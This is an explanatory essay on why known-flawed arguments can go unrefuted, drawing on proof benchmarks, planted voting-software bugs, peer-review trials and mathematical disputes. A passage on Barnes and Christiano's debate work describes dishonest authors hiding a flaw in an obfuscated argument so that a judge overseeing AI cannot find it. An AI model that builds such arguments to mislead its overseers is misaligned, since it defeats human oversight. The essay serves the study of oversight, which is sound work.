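# Why a flawed argument can go unrefuted by an expert who knows it is flawed

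## Knowing that an argument is wrong and finding where it is wrong

People often have good reason to reject an argument's conclusion before they know what is wrong with the argument. If two totals that should match are different, a bookkeeper knows that some entry is wrong but may still need a day to find it. The same thing happens in mathematics, philosophy and software review. It has also become a practical problem for people who supervise AI systems, because those systems now produce reasoning that is too long or too technical for a person to check line by line.

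A schoolbook "proof" that 2 = 1 shows the gap on a small scale:

1. Let a and b be equal and not zero: a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Replace a with b, since they are equal: 2b = b.
7. Divide both sides by b: 2 = 1.

Everyone who reaches line 7 knows that something has gone wrong. The error is in line 5, which divides by a − b. Since a equals b, this is division by zero, which has no meaning. A reader who has forgotten all algebra can be as certain as a professor that the proof fails but have no idea which line is wrong.

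This error is easy to find because anyone can test each line separately. If a and b are both 1, the first four lines are true (1 = 1, 1 = 1, 0 = 0, 0 = 0), but line 5 becomes 2 = 1. In a chain of 100 such steps, a checker could find a bad step in at most seven tests by testing the middle line, then repeating the process in the second half if that line is true or in the first half if it is false. This method works only if the checker can tell whether the middle line is true without relying on the argument itself, and for many arguments there is no way to do that.

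### Terms, and two measurements

A *step* is one claim in an argument and the inference that supports it from earlier claims. A *flaw* is a false claim or an invalid inference on which the conclusion depends. *Locating* a flaw means identifying which step fails, which is more than knowing that some step must fail. The *author* makes the argument, the *expert* is a capable critic who examines it, and the *judge* is a less expert person or AI model who must decide whether to believe the author or the expert.

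To find where an argument is wrong, a checker has to find an error on which the conclusion depends. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) had mathematicians mark errors in AI-written proofs and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation. The earliest mistake in a proof is often harmless, and a checker who stops there may miss the later step that ruins the argument.

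The same researchers tested separately whether AI models could tell that a proof was invalid and whether they could find the error. They gave eleven models 888 proofs and asked whether each was valid, and why. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection only if the model's reasons and the location it gave for the error also matched the experts' notes, the figure fell to 55.1%. So about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Some of its correct rejections may also have been luck, since it rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. Across all the models, the average fall was 12.3 percentage points. The models had only the proof to go on. An expert with separate evidence against the conclusion is better placed to say that a flaw exists, but that evidence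 may not help in finding it.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "binary accuracy" (judging whether a proof is valid) and "exact accuracy" (identifying the first step that fails, if any does). On 350 olympiad-style problems, GPT-5.4's exact accuracy was 72.29%. It rose to 81.43% with a system that split the proofs into smaller steps and translated some of them into Lean, a language for formal proofs in which a computer can check every inference. The paper also warns that when an argument goes from a to b and then from b to c, a strong checker may find its own route from a to c and report success, even though the author's step through b was false.

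### Three ways to refute

A critic can attack the conclusion with a counterexample. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher of mathematics Lakatos (1963) worked through the case of Euler's formula, which states that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In his proof of 1811, Cauchy removed one face, stretched the remaining surface flat and cut it into triangles. He then took the triangles away one by one until a single triangle was left, on the grounds that the total never changes.

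A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so its total is 4 instead of 2. Lakatos calls this a *global* counterexample because it refutes the conclusion. It also exposes a bad step in the proof, since the hollow cube's surface can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. A *local* counterexample refutes a step but may not refute the conclusion. If someone removes a triangle from the middle of Cauchy's flat network, a face disappears but no edge or corner does, so the total changes and the third stage of the proof is wrong as stated. Euler's formula is still true of the cube. In a cruder example from arithmetic, a pupil cancels the two sixes in 16/64 and gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

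Counterexamples do not always end the dispute. Lhuilier published the hollow cube within about two years of Cauchy's proof. In 1890 the mathematician Jonquières still wrote that the proof had put the formula beyond doubt, and he dismissed the hollow cube as two separate solids that did not deserve to be called a polyhedron.

A critic can also construct a parallel argument that has the same form as the original and plainly acceptable premises, but an absurd conclusion. If the two arguments really are alike, the original reasoning is flawed too. For example, someone might reason that a thousand-step proof is almost certainly right because each step is almost certainly right. A critic could reply with a lottery that has a thousand tickets and one winner. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, so by the same reasoning it is almost certain that every ticket will lose, which is false.

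Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, points out two limits of this method. It refutes the argument without settling whether the conclusion is true, so the thousand-step proof may be perfectly sound. It may also show that something is wrong without showing what. Whoever made the argument can reply by pointing to a relevant difference between the two cases, so the critic has to defend the likeness part by part. Philosophers have long used the ontological argument for the existence of God to examine whether a good parallel entitles anyone to reject an argument that they cannot otherwise fault.

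The remaining way is to find the bad step, and only this way shows what is wrong inside the argument. In the lottery case, the bad step is the move from "each" to "all", which fails because small doubts add up. The author may also have left the bad step unstated. Juthe borrows an example from the logician Edward Damer in which a concertgoer calls a performance of Mahler terrible because the orchestra did not play it as the composer intended. The argument needs the unstated premise that no performance can be good if it departs from the composer's intention, and few people will accept that premise once they see it in writing. Gregory Currie, discussing Lakatos, gives the general rule that if a counterexample refutes the conclusion but none of the stated premises, a hidden premise must be at fault.

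Locating the error is usually the hardest of the three. Lakatos thought that finding a mistake in an ordinary mathematical proof takes as much insight and luck as finding a proof, and that the search for a mistake has sometimes taken decades or centuries.

### The arithmetic of long arguments

An argument's length alone is a reason to doubt it. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that confidence in a merchant's accounts depends on the accountant's skill and the length of the accounts. He held that the same is true of mathematics, because people make mistakes in applying its rules even though the rules are certain.

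Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and an error in one step doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. The chance that every step is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, a checker would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step.

Now suppose that the expert already knows the conclusion is false, and that exactly one of the 100 steps is bad, with nothing to mark it out. The expert can still justify only a 1% doubt about each step, as before, but the chance that all 100 are right has dropped from 37% to zero. The doubts are no longer independent, because if 99 of the steps turn out to be good, the last one must be bad.

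Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes a similar state of mind. A writer believes every statement in a new book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, because readers found errors in the writer's earlier books. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. The expert is in the same position with stronger evidence, because a false conclusion guarantees that the argument contains an error, while past errors only make a new one likely.

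Checking steps at random does little to help. If one of an argument's 100 steps is flawed, an expert who checks 10 of them has a 10% chance of examining the flawed one. If each check catches a flaw only half the time, the chance of finding it drops to 5%, and even checking all 100 steps finds it only half the time. Knowing roughly where to look helps much more. An expert who learns that the flaw is among 20 particular steps, and checks 10 of those, has a 50% chance of finding it with perfect checks and a 25% chance with checks that catch a flaw half the time.

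It is extreme to assume that every step is equally doubtful. Experienced checkers usually know which kinds of step tend to fail, and they check those first. The figures describe what happens when their experience doesn't cover the argument, or when the author has arranged the argument so that experience doesn't help.

### What a judge can make of it

A judge needs no expert to reject a proof that 2 = 1, because anyone can see that the conclusion is false. The judge has more difficulty when he or she cannot understand the reasons for rejecting the conclusion. The expert can then say only that some step is wrong, without saying which. This may be true, but a mistaken or dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge cannot prove that critic wrong about a particular step because the critic has not named one.

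Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, which concerns a procedure where two people or AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one side that calls an error unlikely enough to ignore, and another side that thinks an error is likely but cannot point to it. Inspecting the steps may not settle the matter, because almost every step in a flawed argument is right, as every step in a sound one is.

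With the earlier figures, the judge learns little from checking steps at random. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, then checks ten random steps perfectly and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument always gives that result and a flawed one gives it 90% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to about 53%. If both sides agree that any flaw must be among 20 particular steps, finding no flaw in ten of them should raise that confidence to about 67%.

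The judge has one good way to resolve this, which is to treat the expert's failure to find a flaw as evidence that the argument is sound. This works if the judge has reason to believe that the expert would have found any flaw, which is often a fair assumption for a short proof in a familiar field. Barnes and Christiano list three circumstances in which it doesn't help. The assumption may be false, the person defending a sound argument may not know whether it is true, or the defender may know it is true from long practice with similar problems but be unable to explain this to a layperson.

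### Honest mistakes, planted flaws and flaws that nobody can locate

How the flaw got there and what the author knows about it also matter. An author who has made an honest mistake believes the conclusion and has no reason to hide anything. He or she can explain what each step was meant to do, and may find the error while explaining. However, an author who notices a problem does not always fix it. Lakatos reports that Euler noticed the trouble in a proof of his own formula for solids and gave the proof up, and that Lhuilier later repaired it with what he called a "trifling observation".

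An author who plants a flaw in an argument knows where it is. A dishonest author can steer attention away from the flawed step, and the expert can watch for evasive answers when questions come near it. Researchers also plant flaws openly to test checkers, because recording each flaw lets them score exactly which checkers found it.

The hardest case is the *obfuscated argument*. Its author and an equally able critic both know that its conclusion is false, but neither can locate its few flaws. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in debates they staged between people over physics problems. Questioning the author about the steps achieves little, because the author can truthfully answer that each one, taken alone, is probably right.

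## Planted bugs in a voting program, with reviewers told where to look

In 2007, Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, planted bugs in a voting program and asked a small group of reviewers to find them. Yee had written the program, Pvote, so that other people could check all of it. It had about 460 lines, compared with more than 50,000 in the software of one of Diebold's commercial voting machines a few years earlier.

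Yee and Wagner planted three bugs, which they classed as easy, medium and hard to find, in one stretch of about 100 lines. They told the reviewers which stretch it was and that it contained at least one bug, but not how many. The reviewers spent about 20 person-hours on the task, and none of them found the hard bug.

These reviewers had more help than most people who check someone else's reasoning. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints a message in which Wagner invited the public to try the exercise and described how the original review had worked. The reviewers had the whole program, because the marked lines might not make sense without the rest. Yee and Wagner explained the design and answered questions. They also supplied an "assurance document", a detailed argument that Pvote was secure, did its job and had no bugs. Yee had tried to make the code easy to verify,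 and the bugs went in afterwards, so no one had made the program confusing on purpose.

However, the reviewers couldn't find the bug in the ordinary way, by starting from a run that goes wrong and working back to the line responsible. Before an election, officials often run a "logic and accuracy test", in which they cast some ballots, usually with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the machine's totals. Wagner says he and Yee deliberately chose a bug that this test would miss. Anyone who ran the program on a few ordinary ballots would have seen correct results.

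A bug can survive testing if it takes effect only in conditions that testers are unlikely to create. Graduate students at Rice University used simple forms of this trick when they planted bugs in another voting program, Hack-a-Vote, for a security course. One team's bug changed votes only after a certain number of people had voted. Another team's bug worked only on terminals numbered above two, because the team guessed that testers would use no more than two.

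### Help from people who might be lying

Yee and Wagner wanted to imitate a dishonest insider, so they warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might not tell the truth. To save time, though, they promised to answer honestly any factual question that a reviewer could in principle check independently, such as how a Python feature works or what the code does when it runs.

That promise did not cover questions about purpose, such as why a line is there or whether the program needs it, which are often the most useful questions to ask an honest author. The Pvote reviewers had to work out what each line was for before they could judge whether it did its job. They could not rely on the assurance document either, because once the bugs were in the program, it was an argument for a false conclusion, written by people the reviewers had been warned about.

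The warning that there was "at least one bug" also became less useful once a reviewer had found one. The reviewer then couldn't tell whether the code contained two more bugs or none, and had less reason to go over the same 100 lines again. A reviewer who knew that there were three bugs would have known to keep looking after finding the first.

Nobody can say how much this mattered, because the review had no control group that was told the number of bugs, wasn't told the region, or had another 20 hours. There were also so few reviewers that luck could matter. If four reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of finding a bug, all four will miss it one time in 16. The review therefore can't give a reliable estimate of how often reviewers miss bugs. But one case is enough to show that a bug can survive a search by people who know it exists and roughly where it is, and the review does show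 that.

### Why 100 lines can be too much to check

Twenty hours for 99 lines is about 12 minutes a line, so lack of time to read a line probably doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the hard bug. A better explanation is that a bug can lie in how two lines work together, even when each line is reasonable on its own.

Ninety-nine lines make 4,851 pairs (99 × 98 ÷ 2). If the reviewers had divided these among themselves without overlap, 20 hours would have given them about 15 seconds for each pair. A line in the marked region can also conflict with a line elsewhere in the program. The 361 lines outside the region add 35,739 pairs, which reduces the time for each pair to less than two seconds. If three lines have to combine to cause the problem, the region alone contains 156,849 combinations.

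Knowing the region also helps less with this kind of bug. If a bug is on a single line, the hint cuts the number of places to look from 460 to 99, a reduction of almost four-fifths. If it is in a pair of lines, at least one of which is in the region, the hint cuts the number of possible pairs from 105,570 to 40,590. That is a reduction of only about three-fifths, and it leaves far more pairs to check than the program has lines.

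These figures overstate the work, because most pairs of lines are unrelated. A reviewer follows a value, such as a voter's choice, from the line where it enters the program to the line that records it, and ignores lines that never use or change it. Good programmers also try to keep connections between lines few and visible, as Yee did. But the reviewer still has to decide which lines are connected, and a well-chosen bug may depend on a connection that isn't apparent.

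The Hack-a-Vote program kept its totals in a table with one entry for each candidate. It matched votes to entries using two short pieces of code that checked whether two candidates were the same person. For one of the bugs, a team of students rewrote this code so that two candidates counted as the same if one name was the beginning of the other, as with "Sam Wood" and "Sam Woodward". One candidate would then receive both candidates' votes, and the other would vanish from the results. Someone who read only the vote-counting code would have found nothing wrong. Other students who audited the program noticed the change but did not work out its effect, though a mistake in the planted code may have made it harder to analyze.

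The students did well overall. Each team had a week to audit two other teams' versions of the program, which was about 2,000 lines long, and two teams audited each version. Only one planted bug escaped both teams assigned to it, and both teams found about two-thirds of the bugs. But the students had already worked with the clean program and could look for differences from what they remembered. The course's honor code forbade them to compare the two versions by computer, which would have revealed the changes at once. Wagner took a similar precaution in 2013 when he left part of the assurance document out of his public challenge because it contained the original code. A reviewer with a correct copy can find a planted bug without understanding it, but people who check a new argument have no such copy.

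A bug can also be a missing line. To find it, the reviewer has to think of a check that the author left out, and reading the existing lines more slowly may not help.

### A warning that gives no location

A larger experiment from 2021 compared this kind of missing-check bug with a more familiar one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The change contained one of two security vulnerabilities, assigned at random, and both came from a failure to check what a user had typed.

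In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID number into a database command without checking it. An attacker could type part of a command in place of the ID, and the database would run it. This bug is called SQL injection, and it's a standard textbook example. In the other version, employees could buy extra vacation days, and the program multiplied the number of days by a price without checking that the number was positive, so someone who asked for minus five days would receive money.

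The participants first reviewed the code without knowing the study was about security. Braz and colleagues then told them the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type or location, and invited those who had not found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it before the warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
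| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Of the 146 participants, 60 missed a vulnerability they had been told was there. The kind of vulnerability mattered more than the warning. Even after the warning, only 32% of the second group had found the unchecked number, about half the share of the first group that found the SQL injection without a warning. Braz and colleagues describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found in the first review, but that figure is an odds ratio. The probability of finding it was about three times as high.

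Neither vulnerability takes much expertise to understand. Anyone who can follow the multiplication can see what happens with a negative number, once someone suggests trying one. The participants who recognized SQL injection often said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had dealt with it before. The code reminded them of an attack they already knew. Nothing in the other version did that, so reviewers had to work out the attack themselves. Those who succeeded mostly credited a habit, such as always checking what users can type in.

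The participants' explanations also show how a warning can mislead. Braz and colleagues had put an ordinary programming error into both versions to see whether people were taking the task seriously. In eight comments, people who never found the unchecked number said they had taken this error for the vulnerability. Having found something wrong, they thought they were done, the same difficulty that "at least one bug" created in the Pvote review. By contrast, a few participants had noticed the SQL injection the first time but were not sure it was a real fault until the warning came.

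The 20 people who succeeded on the second look might have done so without any warning, just by reading the code again. Braz and colleagues had no group that took a second look without a warning. Still, nobody newly reported the ordinary error the second time, although 70 participants had missed it in the first review. This suggests the warning helped by changing what people looked for, and several participants gave that explanation. The second look was also optional for anyone who believed they had already found the vulnerability, so some of the 60 may never have taken it. The participants were volunteers reviewing a stranger's code online, and had little reason to spend as long on it as they might on their own company's software.

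### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have run similar experiments on the experts who review papers before publication. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. The study mainly tested whether reviewers would do better if they did not know who wrote the paper, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group received the paper in the usual way and did not know it was part of an experiment, so the low average doesn't seem to come from reviewers taking an experiment less seriously than real work.

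A later experiment with reviewers for the *BMJ*, which Schroter and others reported in 2008, gives a better estimate of how much reviewers miss. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes how 607 reviewers received three reports of medical trials, each with nine major errors added and the authors' names removed. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on peer review, there were also five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors, or about a third at best. Their results varied widely. The lowest of these averages had a standard deviation of 1.9, so it was not unusual for a reviewer to find at most one major error.

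Unlike someone searching for a known bug, a journal reviewer who finds two serious errors may already have enough reason to reject the paper, and has little to gain by finding seven more. The count also includes only the errors that reviewers wrote down. The figures are therefore a fair guide to what an editor learns from one report, but they may understate what a reviewer could find if warned and given a reason to keep looking.

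Training did little to improve reviewers' performance. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that *BMJ* reviewers who studied a self-teaching package found more errors afterwards and rejected more papers, but the benefit did not seem to last. Reviewers who attended a workshop did not improve significantly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with a total of 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports.

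These two findings conflict less than they seem to. The combined analysis merged the workshop and the self-teaching package, which could hide a benefit that only one of them had. It also measured the general quality of a report, which can improve without the reviewer naming more errors. Its results varied a good deal between trials, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But neither source gives much reason to expect a short course to take a reviewer from finding a third of the errors to finding nearly all of them.

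### What more reviewers can add

If one reviewer misses most of the errors, the obvious remedy is to use several. Suppose each reviewer has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all k reviewers miss it is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The *BMJ* reviewers who found, on average, 2.58 of nine major errors each had about a 29% chance of finding a given error. At that rate, two reviewers would have a 49% chance of finding it, three would have 64%, five would have 82% and nine would have 95%. Nine is a lot of reviewers for one paper, but the result is encouraging because it suggests that enough mediocre reviewers can together check a paper well.

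The Hack-a-Vote audits partly support this. About two-thirds of the bugs were found by both teams and nearly all the rest by only one, so an average team must have missed about one bug in six. Together, the two teams missed only one bug in the whole course.

But the formula holds only if reviewers fail independently, and reviewers who have read the same textbooks tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are of a familiar kind, which each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding, and the other half are of a kind none of them would think of. Each reviewer then finds 30% of flaws on average. With p at 30%, the formula gives ten reviewers a 97% chance of finding any given flaw. The true figure is about 50%, and an eleventh reviewer with the same background would barely raise it, because the first ten will find almost every familiar flaw and none of them would find the others.

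The loss begins with the second reviewer. A flaw that the first reviewer missed is more likely to be of the unfamiliar kind, so in this example the second reviewer has only a 17% chance of finding it, instead of 30%.

Real blind spots are rarely so complete, but the figures from Braz and colleagues show the same effect in a milder form. Before the warning, 45% of all participants found the vulnerability. Based on that average alone, at least one of three reviewers would be expected to find a vulnerability 84% of the time. With the separate rates for each kind, three reviewers would find the SQL injection 96% of the time but the unchecked number only 51% of the time. Reaching 95% on the unchecked number would take 13 reviewers, or more if some developers habitually test for negative numbers and others don't, as is probably the case.

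For the same reason, how reviewers work matters as well as how many there are. If they all start from the same explanation of a program, as the Pvote reviewers did with the assurance document, they may all accept the same mistaken idea of what a line is for. Discussion can have a similar effect if the first person to speak persuades the others that some part of the code is safe. An organization that can afford only three reviewers will usually do better if it chooses people with different training and has them work separately before they compare findings.

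More reviewers also raise more false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues. If five reviewers each made that mistake independently, at least one would reject a valid proof about 67% of the time. Whoever receives the reports can sort out these false alarms more easily if each reviewer has to name the step that fails.

Shared blind spots matter most when the reviewers find nothing. Suppose a judge starts out thinking an argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and ten reviewers then find no flaw in it. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw if there was one, the judge can lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 50% to about 3%. If half of all flaws are of a kind that these reviewers never notice, the judge should still put the chance at about 33%.

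## A published theorem with a counterexample and no located error

The Pvote reviewers knew that the program contained a bug because Yee and Wagner had told them. A counterexample can likewise show readers that a mathematical proof contains a mistake. In *∞-groupoids and homotopy types* (1991), Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to prove a theorem about the algebra of shapes. Simpson's *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* gave a counterexample to their main result in October 1998, but Simpson could not point to the mistake in their proof. Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

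He later gave the year of publication as 1989, which is slightly too early. A Moscow journal received Voevodskii and Kapranov's two-page announcement, *∞-Groupoids as a model for a homotopy category*, on 11 January 1990 and printed it that year. The full 18-page paper followed in 1991.

### What the theorem claimed

Topologists often treat two shapes as the same if bending, stretching and shrinking can turn one into the other. These changes preserve the shape's *homotopy type*. One way to record it is to list the points of the shape, the paths between points, the deformations that turn one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on. An *∞-groupoid* is an algebraic structure with all these levels. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck had suggested that such structures could describe every homotopy type.

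The difficulty lies in the rules for combining paths. The usual way to join two paths is to give each of them half of the available time. If three paths are joined by combining the first two and then adding the third, they take a quarter, a quarter and a half of the time. If the last two are combined first, they take a half, a quarter and a quarter. Both results follow the same route with different timing, so they are not equal, although one can gradually change into the other.

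Grothendieck therefore had in mind "weak" structures, whose rules hold only up to a deformation. These are hard to define, because the deformations need rules of their own, and so do the deformations between them. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that "strict" structures were enough. In these, the rules for combining things are exact equations, and only reversing a path or deformation can be approximate. They avoided the timetable problem by letting paths have different lengths, so that joining two paths adds their lengths. If they had been right, mathematicians would have needed weak structures much less.

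They knew an algebra of this kind could be too strict. Their introduction cited earlier work by Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins showing that structures with exact inverses cannot represent every shape when there are three or more levels. They thought allowing approximate inverses removed the problem.

### Simpson's counterexample

Simpson's counterexample is the ordinary sphere, the surface of a ball. He proved that no strict structure can correctly describe its first three levels.

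The trouble comes from an old piece of algebra. Take a path that stays at one point, and let a and b be deformations that begin and end with that path. There are two ways to combine them: one after the other, written a ∗ b, and side by side, written a · b. A strict structure has an exact rule connecting the two:

(a · b) ∗ (c · d) = (a ∗ c) · (b ∗ d)

Now let e be the deformation that does nothing. Putting e into the rule in two different ways gives:

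a ∗ b = (a · e) ∗ (e · b) = (a ∗ e) · (e ∗ b) = a · b

a ∗ b = (e · a) ∗ (b · e) = (e ∗ b) · (a ∗ e) = b · a

So a · b equals b · a exactly. In a real shape, the two are usually not equal, but one can be deformed into the other. For example, two discs on a table can swap places in two different ways, by passing each other clockwise or counterclockwise. On the sphere, the difference between the two swaps matters. A strict structure cannot record that difference because it has only the equation a · b = b · a in place of the two swaps.

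Simpson argued by contradiction. If a strict structure matched the sphere, the exact equation would let him separate its third level from its second. The sphere's third cohomology group, which measures a kind of three-dimensional feature, would then be nonzero. But that group is zero, because the sphere is a two-dimensional surface.

Simpson presented the underlying phenomenon as well known, and other mathematicians had already proved similar results, but those results did not directly contradict the 1991 paper. Some concerned structures with exact inverses. Another assumed the standard method of turning an algebraic structure back into a shape, whereas Kapranov and Voevodsky had built their own. Simpson therefore proved his result for every such method that preserves certain basic measurements of a shape, called homotopy groups.

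This made his argument stronger, but it also meant he did not have to follow the details of their construction, so his proof could not show where they had gone wrong. He concluded that if two particular propositions in their paper were true, the main result was false. This shows only that at least one of the three statements is false.

He wrote out one proof that Kapranov and Voevodsky had left to the reader, and it held up. He also remarked that their argument was unclear about identity elements, the do-nothing elements such as e, and guessed that the argument would work for structures without exact identities. He suspected where the error was but did not identify a false step.

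### Why both sides could keep their beliefs

Voevodsky explained his side in a March 2014 talk, *Univalent Foundations*, and in a written account published that summer, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. He and Kapranov had already thought of a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. When Simpson's paper appeared without identifying a mistake in theirs, Voevodsky says, it was unclear whether the error was in their proof or in Simpson's counterexample.

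Both sides can have reasons beyond stubbornness to stand by their own papers. If an outsider thinks each paper, taken alone, has a 90% chance of being right, that chance falls to about 47% for each once the outsider learns that they contradict each other. The remaining probability is that both contain errors. But if an author starts out 99% sure of his own proof and 90% sure of his critic's, he should still be about 91% sure of his own after learning of the contradiction. A critic who starts with those percentages reversed can be about as sure that the author is wrong.

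If a second critic reaches the same conclusion by an independent argument that also has a 90% chance of being right, the author's confidence should fall from 91% to about 50%, a larger drop than the first argument caused. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) gave such an argument, a different proof that approximate inverses do not help. It showed that for shapes in which every loop can shrink to a point, such as the sphere, structures with approximate inverses represent nothing at the third level that structures with exact inverses cannot.

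The two sides were also less evenly matched than Voevodsky's description suggests. Simpson wrote out his main argument in detail, and it fitted what specialists already knew about strict structures. For several of their proofs, Kapranov and Voevodsky gave only remarks such as "Obvious", "Left to the reader" or a comment that the proof resembled the previous one. A critic looking for the flaw in such a paper first has to reconstruct the missing steps.

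Reputation helped the disagreement continue. Mathematicians rely on a system of trust, Voevodsky said, and by 1998 he and Kapranov both had strong reputations. Simpson's paper raised enough doubt that other researchers stopped using the theorem, which protected their work from the error, but none of them came forward to challenge Voevodsky and Kapranov. As a result, the two people best placed to find the faulty step were under little pressure to look for it.

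According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky went through the details for years without much progress before he confirmed in 2013 that the theorem was "plainly wrong". He said that he and Kapranov had proved the difficult cases but had never bothered to check the simple one, where the claim was false. He then added a warning to his list of publications, crediting Simpson with showing the main theorem was false.

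### The sentence that fails

Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, identified the fatal mistake as one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. Others had already suspected that lemma.

The 1991 proof has two halves. The first connects shapes to collections of diagrams, and the second connects those diagrams to strict algebra. Hadzihasanovic found that Kapranov and Voevodsky had chosen an unsuitable class of diagrams. He proved a version of the first half with a better class, but changing the class cannot repair the second half. A critic who stopped at the choice of diagrams would therefore have missed the reason the theorem is false.

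In the faulty sentence, Kapranov and Voevodsky concluded that if two diagrams represent the same thing in the strict algebra, a series of elementary moves must lead from one to the other. These moves regroup the pieces or insert or remove pieces that do nothing. But the algebra sometimes makes two diagrams equal when the original shape contains no deformation from one to the other.

Hadzihasanovic's counterexample to the sentence uses the sphere again. He built two diagrams, one for each way of swapping a and b. The strict algebra treats both as the same do-nothing element, so by the 1991 argument there should be a way to get from one to the other, but on the sphere there is none. In Lakatos's terms, he had turned a global counterexample, which refutes the theorem, into a local one, which refutes a step.

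In hindsight, the right way to locate the flaw was to follow Simpson's sphere through the proof until reaching a false sentence. Doing this precisely was hard, because the rules for such diagrams are intricate and the original paper gives few details. Hadzihasanovic presented the counterexample at the end of a paper of about 90 pages, most of which develops a new theory of diagrams.

Henry (2018), in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture*, thought the main problem was that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated the diagrams could be. He also found that their method does not carry over directly to structures without identities, although Simpson had guessed it would. If the class of diagrams is broad enough, some of them lack a property that the original proof needs. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025), which Hadzihasanovic co-wrote, credits both him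 and Henry with finding specific mistakes and treats Simpson's refutation as conclusive.

### Mistakes in work that people did use

The theorem's flaw may have survived for so long because other researchers avoided it, but Voevodsky also described an error in a paper that people used heavily. He wrote "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers" in 1992–93, and several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars from 1993 onward without noticing that a key lemma was false.

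Voevodsky found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while giving lectures on the subject at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He could not save the lemma, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all its applications, and he published a corrected argument in 2006. Because the results that depended on the false lemma still held, no counterexample to them could have exposed the mistake.

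In his experience, mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author, the argument is hard to check, and it resembles others they know to be correct. He also worried that mistakes could accumulate, since every proof that relies on a flawed one has the same flaw (Quanta Magazine, 2015). He turned to proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs.

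A mistake can take years to repair even after someone finds it. Voevodsky recalled that Andrei Suslin found an error in the proof of the first lemma of a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after the paper appeared. Bloch's replacement for one paragraph ran to 30 pages and did not become public until 1993.

### The abc dispute: a named step and no agreement

The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is nearly the reverse of the Kapranov–Voevodsky case. His critics have named the step they reject, but nobody has a counterexample to the conclusion.

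The conjecture concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. The product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers is usually larger than c, but not always. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The conjecture is that if the product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the result in only finitely many cases.

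Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted his proof in 2012 in four papers totaling about 500 pages. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they rejected the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, from which the main inequality follows. Mochizuki's argument uses several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that once these copies are matched up consistently, the inequality no longer gives any useful information. They thought small changes could not repair the gap.

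Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory into a different one. He argued that the copies must remain distinct even where they look identical, and that treating them as the same removed the essential point. His institute's journal, of which he was an editor, published the papers in 2021 after excluding him from the editorial process. Many number theorists still did not accept the proof.

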